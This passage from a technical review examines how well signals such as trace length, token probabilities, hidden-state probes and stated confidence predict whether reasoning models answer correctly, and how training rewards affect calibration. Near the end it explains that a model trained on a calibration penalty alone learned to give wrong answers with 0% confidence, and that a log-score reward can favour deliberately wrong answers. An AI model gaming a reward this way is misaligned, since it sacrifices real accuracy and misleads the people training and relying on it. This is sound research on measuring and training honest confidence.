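The simplest alternative is trace length. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. The two groups still overlapped heavily, so a long trace on one question is only weak evidence of an error.

Reasoning length can work very well as a signal on a familiar kind of question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROC figures from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. On other kinds of questions, the AUROC for length fell for every model, by between 0.079 and 0.220, and length transferred less well than any other signal in the study. Length takes little compute to measure, and some providers report the number of reasoning tokens even when they hide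 the text. But it doesn't convert naturally into a probability, because 4,000 tokens may be a lot for a trivia question and very little for a competition problem.

#### Token probabilities throughout the trace

A model's token probabilities while it is still working may be more informative than those at the end. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method called DeepConf on this idea. At each position $i$ in the trace, it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

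$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

The value is high when one token dominates, because the others are then very improbable. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 99% and 1% give 2.31, while 50% and 50% give 0.69. The value has no upper limit and can't be read as a chance of being right.

An average over a long trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf therefore averages over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its least confident windows. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. With 512 traces for a question, the system can keep the 10% with the highest scores and take a vote among them, weighted by score. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics competitions, using the version based on the last tokens:

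| Model and competition | One trace | Majority of 512 | Vote among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The filter helped DeepSeek-8B a great deal but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's HMMT score by four points. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to the filter keeping confident but wrong traces and discarding correct ones.

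A second version saves computation by stopping a trace once its confidence falls below a threshold set from the first 16 traces. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 84.7%, with an accuracy of 97.9%. The 99.9% accuracy that the abstract reports alongside this reduction came from the version that generates every trace in full. Even with the reduction, the model used about 49 million tokens on 30 problems, or 1.6 million per problem.

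*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) retested the method with fixed token budgets and got much worse results. On the BRUMO 2025 competition with a budget of 250,000 tokens, a plain majority vote got 66.9% right. Keeping only the top 10% of traces got 28.9% or 30.3%, depending on the version, while keeping the top 90% got 64.6% or 63.9%. A small budget produces few traces, so a strict filter may leave hardly any votes.

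DeepConf chooses an answer, whereas verbal confidence is mostly meant to show whether an answer deserves trust. Fu, Wang and colleagues found that DeepConf improved on majority voting, but they didn't compare it with stated confidence, so their results don't show that it is a better reliability signal. DeepConf also needs token probabilities for the whole trace, so it can't be used with most closed reasoning models.

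#### The path of the reasoning text

In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence from the wording of the trace instead. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiple-choice questions without the options and collected four chains of reasoning for each question. They then split each chain into overlapping windows of 30 words and ran them through an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Confidence in an answer option is high if the reasoning near the end of the chain is much closer to that option than to the others.

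They used the second-to-last window because the last one often just states the answer. On GPQA, closeness to an option in the second-to-last window suggested that the option was correct, while closeness in the last window suggested that it was wrong. This resembles the problem with token probabilities read after a finished trace.

The researchers combined this measure with stated confidence and with "coverage", which is based on whether a separate model's list of possible answers includes the correct one. With four runs, the combination had a higher AUROC than agreement among eight runs in all six model-benchmark pairs (median 0.78 versus 0.71). The interval for the difference excluded zero in four of the six pairs.

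In a wider test that added Llama 3.3 70B, the median AUROC was 0.73 for coverage, 0.67 for the path of the reasoning and 0.59 for stated confidence. Stated confidence beat the path measure in only one of nine pairings, Claude on medical exam questions (0.76 against 0.66). It added significant information to the other two signals in six of 18 settings.

This is the strongest evidence here against verbal confidence in frontier models, but it has limits. Coverage had the best median, but the paper describes a judge model that checks the proposed answers against the correct one. If the coverage score depends on that check, nobody could calculate it for a new question without already knowing the answer. The path measure doesn't have this problem, but both it and the combination need marked answers for fitting, while simple agreement doesn't. The path measure also needs a list of candidate answers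 to compare the reasoning with, which open questions don't provide.

### Hidden-state probes

When researchers can read a model's activations, a probe usually beats stated confidence. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a paper from July 2026 with a 2027 conference date, tested five open instruction-tuned models on facts, mathematics and logic. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Kale trained linear probes on the activations at that point, and compared the best layer's probe with the stated figure on the same test questions:

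| Questions | Change in ECE with the probe | Change in AUROC with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |

A probe adds almost no compute to running the model. Kale estimates that, compared with an estimate made from the question alone, probing after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute, and asking for confidence after the answer takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much. Most of the effort goes into collecting marked answers and training the probe. Predictors that Kale trained on one domain, such as facts, also did substantially worse on another, such as mathematics.

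Kale's study leaves larger reasoning models for future work, but Xi and colleagues found an even bigger calibration advantage in their two reasoning models. They trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activations just before the final answer, and then tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
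|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked answers better. On EntityQuestions its AUROC was 0.913, against 0.812 for stated confidence. It always produced a score, whereas Qwen gave no usable confidence in 28% of its NQ-open traces. That is a high rate for a reasoning model, and because of the missing scores, the two columns for NQ-open don't cover exactly the same answers.

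The comparison on TriviaQA is not quite fair, because the probe was trained on thousands of marked answers and stated confidence was not adjusted using any. When Xi and colleagues used marked TriviaQA answers to rescale the stated figures, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, as low as the probe's. The probe did better on the other three sets, where the rescaled figures had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe.

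A probe is much less useful for choosing among several answers to one question. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, because the probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer. Picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote.

Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem with probes that predicted whether a model's repeated answers would differ. They trained a second classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer failed to beat this classifier in nine of 11 cases. A probe can therefore score well by detecting which topics are difficult, so researchers should compare it with such a classifier before concluding that it measures the model's own uncertainty.

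Customers of closed models can't use a probe directly, but a developer can train the model to state the probe's confidence estimate (see the section on training).

### When every run makes the same mistake

All of these signals have trouble detecting an error that the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B each of 1,502 exam questions four times, with the options in different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every signal they tested, including the probe, which averaged 0.67.

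Agreement is especially unreliable when a model repeats the same mistake across runs. In tests by Del and colleagues on GSM8K, agreement across eight runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of only 0.597, probably because the runs nearly always agreed, whether right or wrong. The model's average stated confidence over eight runs had an AUROC of 0.777.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues compared two groups of wrong answers, those where at least one run had found the correct option and those where none had. Agreement between runs and the embedding-based measures were higher for the second group, because runs that all miss the correct answer can easily converge on the same wrong one. Stated confidence was about equal for the two groups. This advantage is modest, since both groups are wrong, but it is a reason to keep verbal confidence alongside repeated runs even when agreement is the stronger signal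 overall.

### Access, cost, evidence and weak points

Costs in this table are relative to one full answer from the model.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Evidence | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | Text of the reply | Almost nothing extra | AUROC of 0.685 to 0.738 across three groups of tasks in open reasoning models | Usually too high; depends on the prompt; sometimes missing |
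| Agreement between runs | Text of several replies | One full trace per run | Below stated confidence on average with up to eight runs, but better in law | Few distinct values with few runs; misses repeated mistakes |
| Agreement and stated confidence combined | Text of two replies | Twice the cost | AUROC of 0.749 to 0.842, better than eight runs of either signal on 14 of 17 tasks | Not a probability without rescaling; untested on the strongest closed models |
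| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost nothing extra | Can beat stated confidence in non-reasoning models; worse in both reasoning models tested on facts | Nearly always high after a trace; changes with the preceding text |
| Trace length | Number of reasoning tokens | Nothing extra | AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 | Carries over poorly to other kinds of questions |
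| Token probabilities over the trace (DeepConf) | Token probabilities for the whole trace | Hundreds of traces in the main tests | Large gains over majority voting for some models, losses for others and in a retest | Not compared with stated confidence; keeps confident mistakes |
| Path of the reasoning text | Text of the reasoning, candidate answers and an embedding model | Four or five traces plus embeddings | Better than stated confidence in eight of nine pairings of model and benchmark | Needs marked answers for fitting; tested only on multiple-choice benchmarks |
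| Hidden-state probe | Internal activations | Little per answer, but marked answers and training first | Much lower ECE and higher AUROC than stated confidence on facts, including in two reasoning models | Weak at choosing between answers to one question; needs checking on each new domain |

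## Does the number track correctness or willingness to commit?

In reasoning models, stated confidence predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran showed this in the June 2026 study cited earlier for comparing stated confidence with token probability. Kumaran also argues that the number is better understood as a report of readiness to commit than as a noisy estimate of correctness. But the test behind that argument can't distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate, and it is even weaker for reasoning models.

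### How the experiment works

The model first answers a question. In a second request, it receives the question, its answer and its reasoning trace, and picks one of the ten confidence labels described earlier. In a third request, it receives the same material without the label, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The standard prompt for the third request includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

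Kumaran ran this on four reasoning models and four sets of questions: SimpleQA converted to four options, science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, hard questions from SuperGPQA, and text-only questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). Each label then gets two scores. One is the usual AUROC for correctness. The other is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model gave had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. The decision-truth gap is the difference:

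$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For gpt-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.96 for the decision and 0.77 for correctness, so the gap was 0.19. These are all sixteen gaps:

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA (hard) | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.041 | +0.052 | +0.154 | +0.093 |
| Qwen 3 235B, thinking | +0.155 | +0.183 | +0.266 | +0.160 |
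| Kimi K2 Think | +0.126 | +0.179 | +0.200 | −0.078 |
| gpt-oss-120B | +0.075 | +0.186 | +0.171 | +0.245 |

The gap is positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16, and the 95% interval is entirely above zero in 13. Token probability shows no such gap, with a median of −0.03 across the seven combinations for which Kumaran could obtain it.

Every model withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones on every set, so the models' decisions had some relation to correctness, but it was sometimes very weak. On HLE, gpt-oss-120B withheld 47% of its wrong answers and 39% of its right ones. Its accuracy was 7% over all answers and would have been about 8% over the answers it chose to give. A confidence score that perfectly predicted those decisions would have given almost no help in finding the right answers.

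### A perfectly calibrated number has the same gap

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that the number measures something other than correctness. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 might abstain whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Every answer it gives would then have higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for predicting whether it answers would be 1.0.

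The AUROC for correctness is lower, because even a perfect probability leaves the outcome uncertain. One in five answers with 80% confidence is wrong. Half of this model's answers are right overall, and an answer with confidence $c$ is right with probability $c$, so the density of confidence among right answers is $2c$. Among wrong answers it is $2(1-c)$, which means that a share $2c - c^2$ of the wrong answers have confidence below $c$. The probability that a right answer outranks a wrong one is therefore

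$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The gap is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, whatever the threshold. This model's number could not be a better estimate of correctness, yet its gap is slightly larger than the median Kumaran found.

The near match between 0.17 and 0.16 is a coincidence, because real models don't use the whole scale evenly, aren't perfectly calibrated, and don't apply a strict threshold. The gap also depends heavily on how a model decides whether to answer. If the same hypothetical model gave 80% of the answers it rated at 80%, and likewise at every other confidence level, its decisions would have the same relation to confidence as correctness does. The gap would then be zero, although its stated confidence would mean the same thing as before.

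Kumaran recognises that if a graded estimate of correctness drives a yes-or-no decision, it will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The paper therefore needs a further test to tell whether the number tracks correctness or willingness to commit.

### Removing what token probability explains

Kumaran developed the test on four models that answered without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, the last two with reasoning switched off. In these models, calibrated token probability was the best available predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for verbal confidence.

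The test fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability, then keeps the remainder, which is positive when the model states more confidence than the line predicts and negative when it states less. Kumaran reasons that if verbal confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. If verbal confidence also contained a separate element tied to commitment, the remainder would predict the decision but not correctness.

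The results fit the second prediction. Over eight combinations of model and question set, the part of the ten-label confidence not shared with token probability predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran reversed the test and removed what token probability shared with verbal confidence, the rest of token probability still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

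#### A mistaken estimate would pass the same test

The prediction for a noisy estimate holds only if the noise enters after the model has formed the estimate it acts on. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of cricket and underrates its knowledge of chemistry. It states higher confidence in its cricket answers and gives more of them to the user, but they are correct no more often than its chemistry answers. The extra confidence predicts whether the model gives an answer but not whether the answer is correct, even though the number is still a biased estimate of correctness.

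The model's estimate can be written as $s = e + b$, where $e$ is the evidence for the answer and $b$ is an error unrelated to whether the answer is right. If the model states $s$, removing $e$ from the stated number leaves $b$. If the model also decides by comparing $s$ with a threshold, a large positive $b$ makes $s$ more likely to cross it, so $b$ predicts the decision. Kumaran's commitment element has the same mathematical form.

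The test can therefore rule out noise that appears only when the model states its number. It can't distinguish readiness to commit from an error in judging correctness that affects both the stated number and the decision. Such shared errors are likely here, because the model bases both on the same question and answer. Kumaran partly accepts this, writing that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

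#### Ties exaggerate the result

In several combinations, the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so answers with unexpectedly high confidence were right less often. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence that confidence is not simply an estimate of correctness, but at least some of the reversal is an artefact of tied ratings.

When a model gives most of its answers the same rating, subtracting a multiple of token probability leaves those answers in reverse order of token probability. The extreme case is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly all of its stated percentages were 100. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 there. What remained of the stated percentage after the subtraction had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing the token probability ranking would give, so the 0.215 contains almost no information about verbal confidence.

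Kumaran also fitted a regression that used the verbal ratings and token probability together, which avoids this problem. Of what the two signals together explained about correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87%, while the ten verbal labels alone accounted for at most 13%. The main finding therefore still holds for non-reasoning models. What verbal confidence adds to token probability has little to do with whether the answer is right.

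Even this result depends on how one measures token probability. Kim and Kang found that token probability changes a lot with the text before the answer, so a different prompt could have left a different remainder.

### Why the case is weaker for reasoning models

Kumaran calls token probability a "partial reference signal" for reasoning models because it reveals little once a trace has settled the answer. In the seven combinations where it was available, its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Removing such a weak signal can still leave plenty of information about correctness.

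The joint regressions suggest that verbal confidence in reasoning models carries information about correctness that token probability doesn't. In six of the seven combinations of model and dataset, verbal confidence alone accounted for 57% to 97% of what the two signals together explained about correctness. The exception was Qwen on SimpleQA, where the two signals explained almost nothing. The total explained was small in every combination, but the pattern is the opposite of the one in non-reasoning models.

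Kumaran used a different test for reasoning models that removed the effects of both token probability and correctness from verbal confidence. The remaining signal kept a median of 87% of verbal confidence's power to predict the decision, measured as AUROC above chance (range 36% to 98%).

The same step also leaves most of the signal in the perfectly calibrated model, so that result isn't strong evidence for a commitment signal. The calibrated model's average confidence is 2/3 on right answers and 1/3 on wrong ones. With a decision threshold of 0.5, subtracting those averages leaves a remainder that predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.92, or 84% of the original power above chance. The subtraction removes so little because a right-or-wrong mark is a crude substitute for a probability. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets the same mark as one with a 5% chance if both turn out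 wrong.

Kumaran's breakdown of variance has a similar weakness. It measures how much of the variation in verbal confidence is associated with the decision after controlling for correctness, and how much is associated with correctness after controlling for the decision. For the reasoning models, the medians are 0.14 for the decision and about 0.05 for correctness. For the perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5, the values are 0.67 and 0.11, an even larger gap.

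There is good evidence that stated confidence and the decision move together in reasoning models, but none of these tests rules out that the number is an estimate of correctness.

### Is there a single internal confidence to compare it with?

Any claim that a model's words differ from its internal confidence requires a measure of that confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used three such measures and found that the measures often disagree. They studied the wording of the reasoning trace rather than a stated percentage. Many users read the trace as a sign of how sure the model is.

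They split each trace into steps. For each step $s_i$, a judge model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compare this rating $D$ with an estimate $C$ of internal confidence:

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

In one example the researchers gave the judge, saying that someone was "probably born in Épinal, France" gets a decisiveness of 0.689. If internal confidence at that step were 0.9, the step would score 0.79. The trace's score is the average of its step scores. The dataset's score averages over the range of confidence that the model uses, so that the most common values don't dominate.

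The three estimates of internal confidence work as follows:

- The recurrent estimate combines the token probabilities in a step with those of earlier steps, using hidden states to decide which earlier material is relevant.
- The DeepConf estimate applies the formula from the previous section to the five most likely tokens at each position. Gani and colleagues divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1.
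- The sampling estimate restarts the model from the same point in the trace ten times. It is the share of the new continuations that agree with the original step.

The table gives averages over five question sets for an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and for QwQ-32B. The last column gives the rank correlation across individual steps between decisiveness and each estimate, averaged over models, datasets and prompts.

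| Estimate | DeepSeek: mean confidence | DeepSeek: match with wording | QwQ: mean confidence | QwQ: match with wording | Correlation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Sampling | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

DeepSeek's wording matches its internal confidence better than QwQ's does under the recurrent and DeepConf estimates, but slightly worse under the sampling estimate. The estimates disagree more for whole traces, where the correlation with decisiveness was 0.631 for DeepConf and only 0.104 for sampling.

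Matches of this size, which Gani and colleagues describe as moderate, are less impressive than they look. Two unrelated numbers, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, differ by 1/3 on average and so would score 0.67, about the same as the sampling scores. The DeepConf scores also depend on the choice of 8 as a divisor. Dividing by 10 instead would turn a confidence of 0.70 into 0.56 and change the match, even though the trace was the same. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the rank correlations, except through values that reach the cap.

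On harder questions, the decisiveness of a model's wording fell far less than its accuracy. DeepSeek got 62.8% of AIME competition problems right and 6.3% of HLE questions, while its average decisiveness fell from 0.834 to 0.680.

Gani and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 made its wording more cautious without lowering the estimates of its internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463 while the recurrent estimate of internal confidence rose from 0.841 to 0.888, and the match between the two fell from 0.821 to 0.529. They conclude that the caution this training adds does not faithfully reflect models' internal uncertainty.

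That conclusion depends on what counts as internal uncertainty. The comparison used only the recurrent and DeepConf estimates, both of which rely on token probabilities. A model trained on these traces may assign a very high probability to the words "Wait, maybe I made a mistake", but that probability measures certainty about the wording, not the solution. Lin and colleagues raised the same objection to token probabilities in 2022. The sampling estimate would have been a useful check because it depends on whether the model repeats the same reasoning.

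Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models they had good insight into their own confidence. Such prompts had improved the match in non-reasoning models, but in reasoning models the average change was about zero. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty that they could put into words. If so, Kumaran removed only one of several signals, and the remainder could contain others that do track correctness.

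### What the model's activations add

Kumaran also looked for the decision inside two non-reasoning models, using activations recorded just after the model's answer and before any mention of abstaining. One linear probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later withhold it.

| Model | AUROC, correctness probe | AUROC, decision probe |
|---|---|---|
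| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The corresponding figures for Gemma 4 were only 0.53 and 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer options. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears later, as the model processes the options and chooses one. Gemma 4's activations also predicted the decision better than verbal confidence and token probability combined, by about 0.12.

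A model's activations predict its own next action better than they predict a fact about the world, which is unsurprising because the same network will compute that action from nearly the same input, while correctness depends on facts the network may not have. A model that acted on a genuine but poor estimate of its accuracy would show the same difference.

The two probes also pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model represents commitment and correctness separately. The result is suggestive, but with thousands of activation dimensions, two directions fitted to different noisy labels will often be close to perpendicular. Gemma 4 is also a poor model for finding a link, because its decisions in this test were almost unrelated to correctness. It withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong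 ones.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. Kumaran found the direction by comparing answers to which Gemma 4 had given high and low verbal confidence, removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability, and added the rest while the model was deciding whether to give its answer. On 200 test questions, steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model rarely abstained without steering.

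This shows that something specific to verbal confidence can influence the decision in Gemma 4. The token probability direction also had an effect. Kumaran couldn't repeat the steering in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate. Neither the probing nor the steering used a reasoning model.

### Do models use confidence when they decide?

Both readings assume a real connection between confidence and the decision. The earlier causal evidence for this connection comes from a March 2026 study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, which tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and non-reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen on four-option factual questions.

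When GPT-4o had to choose one of four answers, it got 63.7% right. With a fifth option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probability in the four-option version predicted which questions it would decline far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when that probability, after calibration, was 77%. It was clearly using some form of confidence to decide when to abstain, but declining more than half of the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points.

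The researchers then steered Gemma 3 towards low or high confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is the most dramatic result in the study, but it is less informative than it appears because of how the researchers built the steering direction. They compared cases in which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases in which the two were closer. The direction therefore partly encodes how near the model was to abstaining, so steering along it should change abstention almost by construction.

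They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the decision rule. But their measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which itself determines whether the model abstains, so the 67% probably overstates the separate effect of confidence.

Telling the models to abstain below a given level of confidence is a cleaner intervention, since it changes only the instruction. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the stated values exactly. According to the fitted model, GPT-4o with 80% confidence would abstain half the time at a threshold of 46%, even though the instruction, taken literally, tells it to answer. Gemma 3 barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of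 100%.

The March evidence on verbal confidence is only correlational. Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probability, although it was worse at predicting correctness. The steering experiment used a direction derived from token probabilities, so it doesn't show that the stated number, or whatever produces it, drives the decision to abstain.

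A model's willingness to commit to an answer can track whether the answer is correct. In July 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found that multimodal models were nearly optimal at withholding low-confidence answers on simple visual judgements, such as which patch had higher contrast. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers almost to the maximum. The confidence signal was the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers. As the stimulus got stronger, this signal rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, as theory predicts for a measure of the evidence. On complex visual reasoning, the signal still helped predict correctness, but it no longer fully showed this pattern.

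#### Decisions that don't follow the number

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports much less consistency between confidence and behaviour. When language models were asked to place bets that maximised a payoff, they often bet against their stated or otherwise elicited confidence. Given a search tool, they sometimes left low-confidence answers unchecked and searched for high-confidence ones. When a user challenged them, they defended low-confidence answers and gave up high-confidence ones.

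The models tested by Wang, Zhou and colleagues were similarly inconsistent, answering almost every question even when a mistake lost them 100 points. These results count against a broad commitment reading, in which the number predicts how a model will generally act on its answer. Kumaran's result is narrower, because it concerns one decision about the same answer, made right after reading the same text, with no stated penalties. Readiness to give a user an answer may differ from readiness to bet on it or defend it in an argument.

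#### An experiment that would separate the readings

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer should show whether stated confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit. The number should fall if it reflects willingness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates correctness, because the evidence for the answer hasn't changed.

Existing studies have run only parts of this experiment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that stated confidence hardly changed, which would suggest that it tracks correctness. But the models' decisions hardly changed either, so their willingness to commit may have stayed the same. In Kumaran's study, removing the cautious wording from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. However, the model had stated its confidence in a separate request without this wording, so we can't tell whether the number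 would have changed too. Researchers would need to ask reasoning models for their confidence both with and without the cautious wording, and check whether it changes along with their decisions.

### What each reading means for a user who sees "90%"

Suppose a reasoning model answers "Cleisthenes" and adds "Confidence: 90%".

If a model's stated confidence is a good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, a user who sees 90% can weigh a one-in-ten chance of error against the consequences of a mistake. The number shouldn't depend on the model's or developer's estimate of how serious a mistake would be.

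If the number is a biased estimate, the user can correct it and then treat it as a probability. But one correction may not work for all questions. In the cricket and chemistry example, a stated 90% would correspond to a different accuracy in each subject, so the user would need a record of past accuracy for each one.

If the number reports readiness to commit, 90% means that the model would probably give this answer even if it could withhold it, which is of little use to someone who already has the answer. The number may also reflect caution that the user didn't choose. Two models with equally good evidence for the answer "Cleisthenes" could state 90% and 60% because one developer trained its model to withhold answers more often. A new line in a hidden system prompt could also change the number without changing what the model knows. These shifts would affect which answers pass a fixed confidence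 threshold. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately would have to change what the number measures as well as its scale.

When a product lets the model abstain, stated confidence becomes less useful for ranking the answers users see, whatever the number tracks, because those answers have already passed a similar filter. For the perfectly calibrated model above, the AUROC for correctness is 0.83 over all answers, but it falls to 0.72 among the answers shown if the model withholds everything below 50% confidence. Stated confidence still helps users choose which answers to check, but less than the AUROC over all answers would imply. It would help even less if it mainly reflected the decision to answer.

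Across the sixteen combinations Kumaran tested, reasoning models' stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.78, and the decision to commit to an answer with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.96. A stated confidence of 90% is therefore usually a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

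## Can training make verbal confidence reliable?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on questions like those it trained on, and part of the improvement carries over to other subjects. The studies that have checked found no sign that training teaches a model to recognise when an answer it gives every time is wrong.

### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In the simplest scheme, a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ whether the model states 20% confidence or 99%, so the reward doesn't favor accurate confidence over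 inaccurate confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and asked the model for its confidence only during testing. It got 63% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time.

### A reward that pays for honesty

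Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $c$ from the mark $z$:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30%, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09. The first section gave the expected squared error as $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

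$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the expected reward. If "Cleisthenes" has an 80% chance of being right and "Solon" 20%, a model that states those probabilities as its confidence has an expected reward of 0.64 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Stating 95% for Cleisthenes would lower the expected reward by only 0.0225, so the reward discourages large overstatements of confidence much more strongly than small ones.

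The reward still has to include a term for correctness. With the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues continued training their model with only that penalty, its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

The mark for a right answer must also be large enough relative to the penalty. If it were only half a point, the expected reward for a model that states its true probability of being right, $p$, would be $p^2 - p/2$, which falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.25. With a squared penalty, one full point is the smallest mark that avoids this problem.

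#### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. It penalises a right answer by $-\ln c$ and a wrong one by $-\ln(1-c)$, so honesty is still the best policy for any given answer. The expected reward of an honest model is then

$$W(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and its slope is

$$W'(p) = 1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, so in that range an answer with a lower chance of being right has a higher expected reward. An answer with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.23, while one with a 25% chance has −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which beats any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. No fixed reward for correctness removes the problem entirely, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

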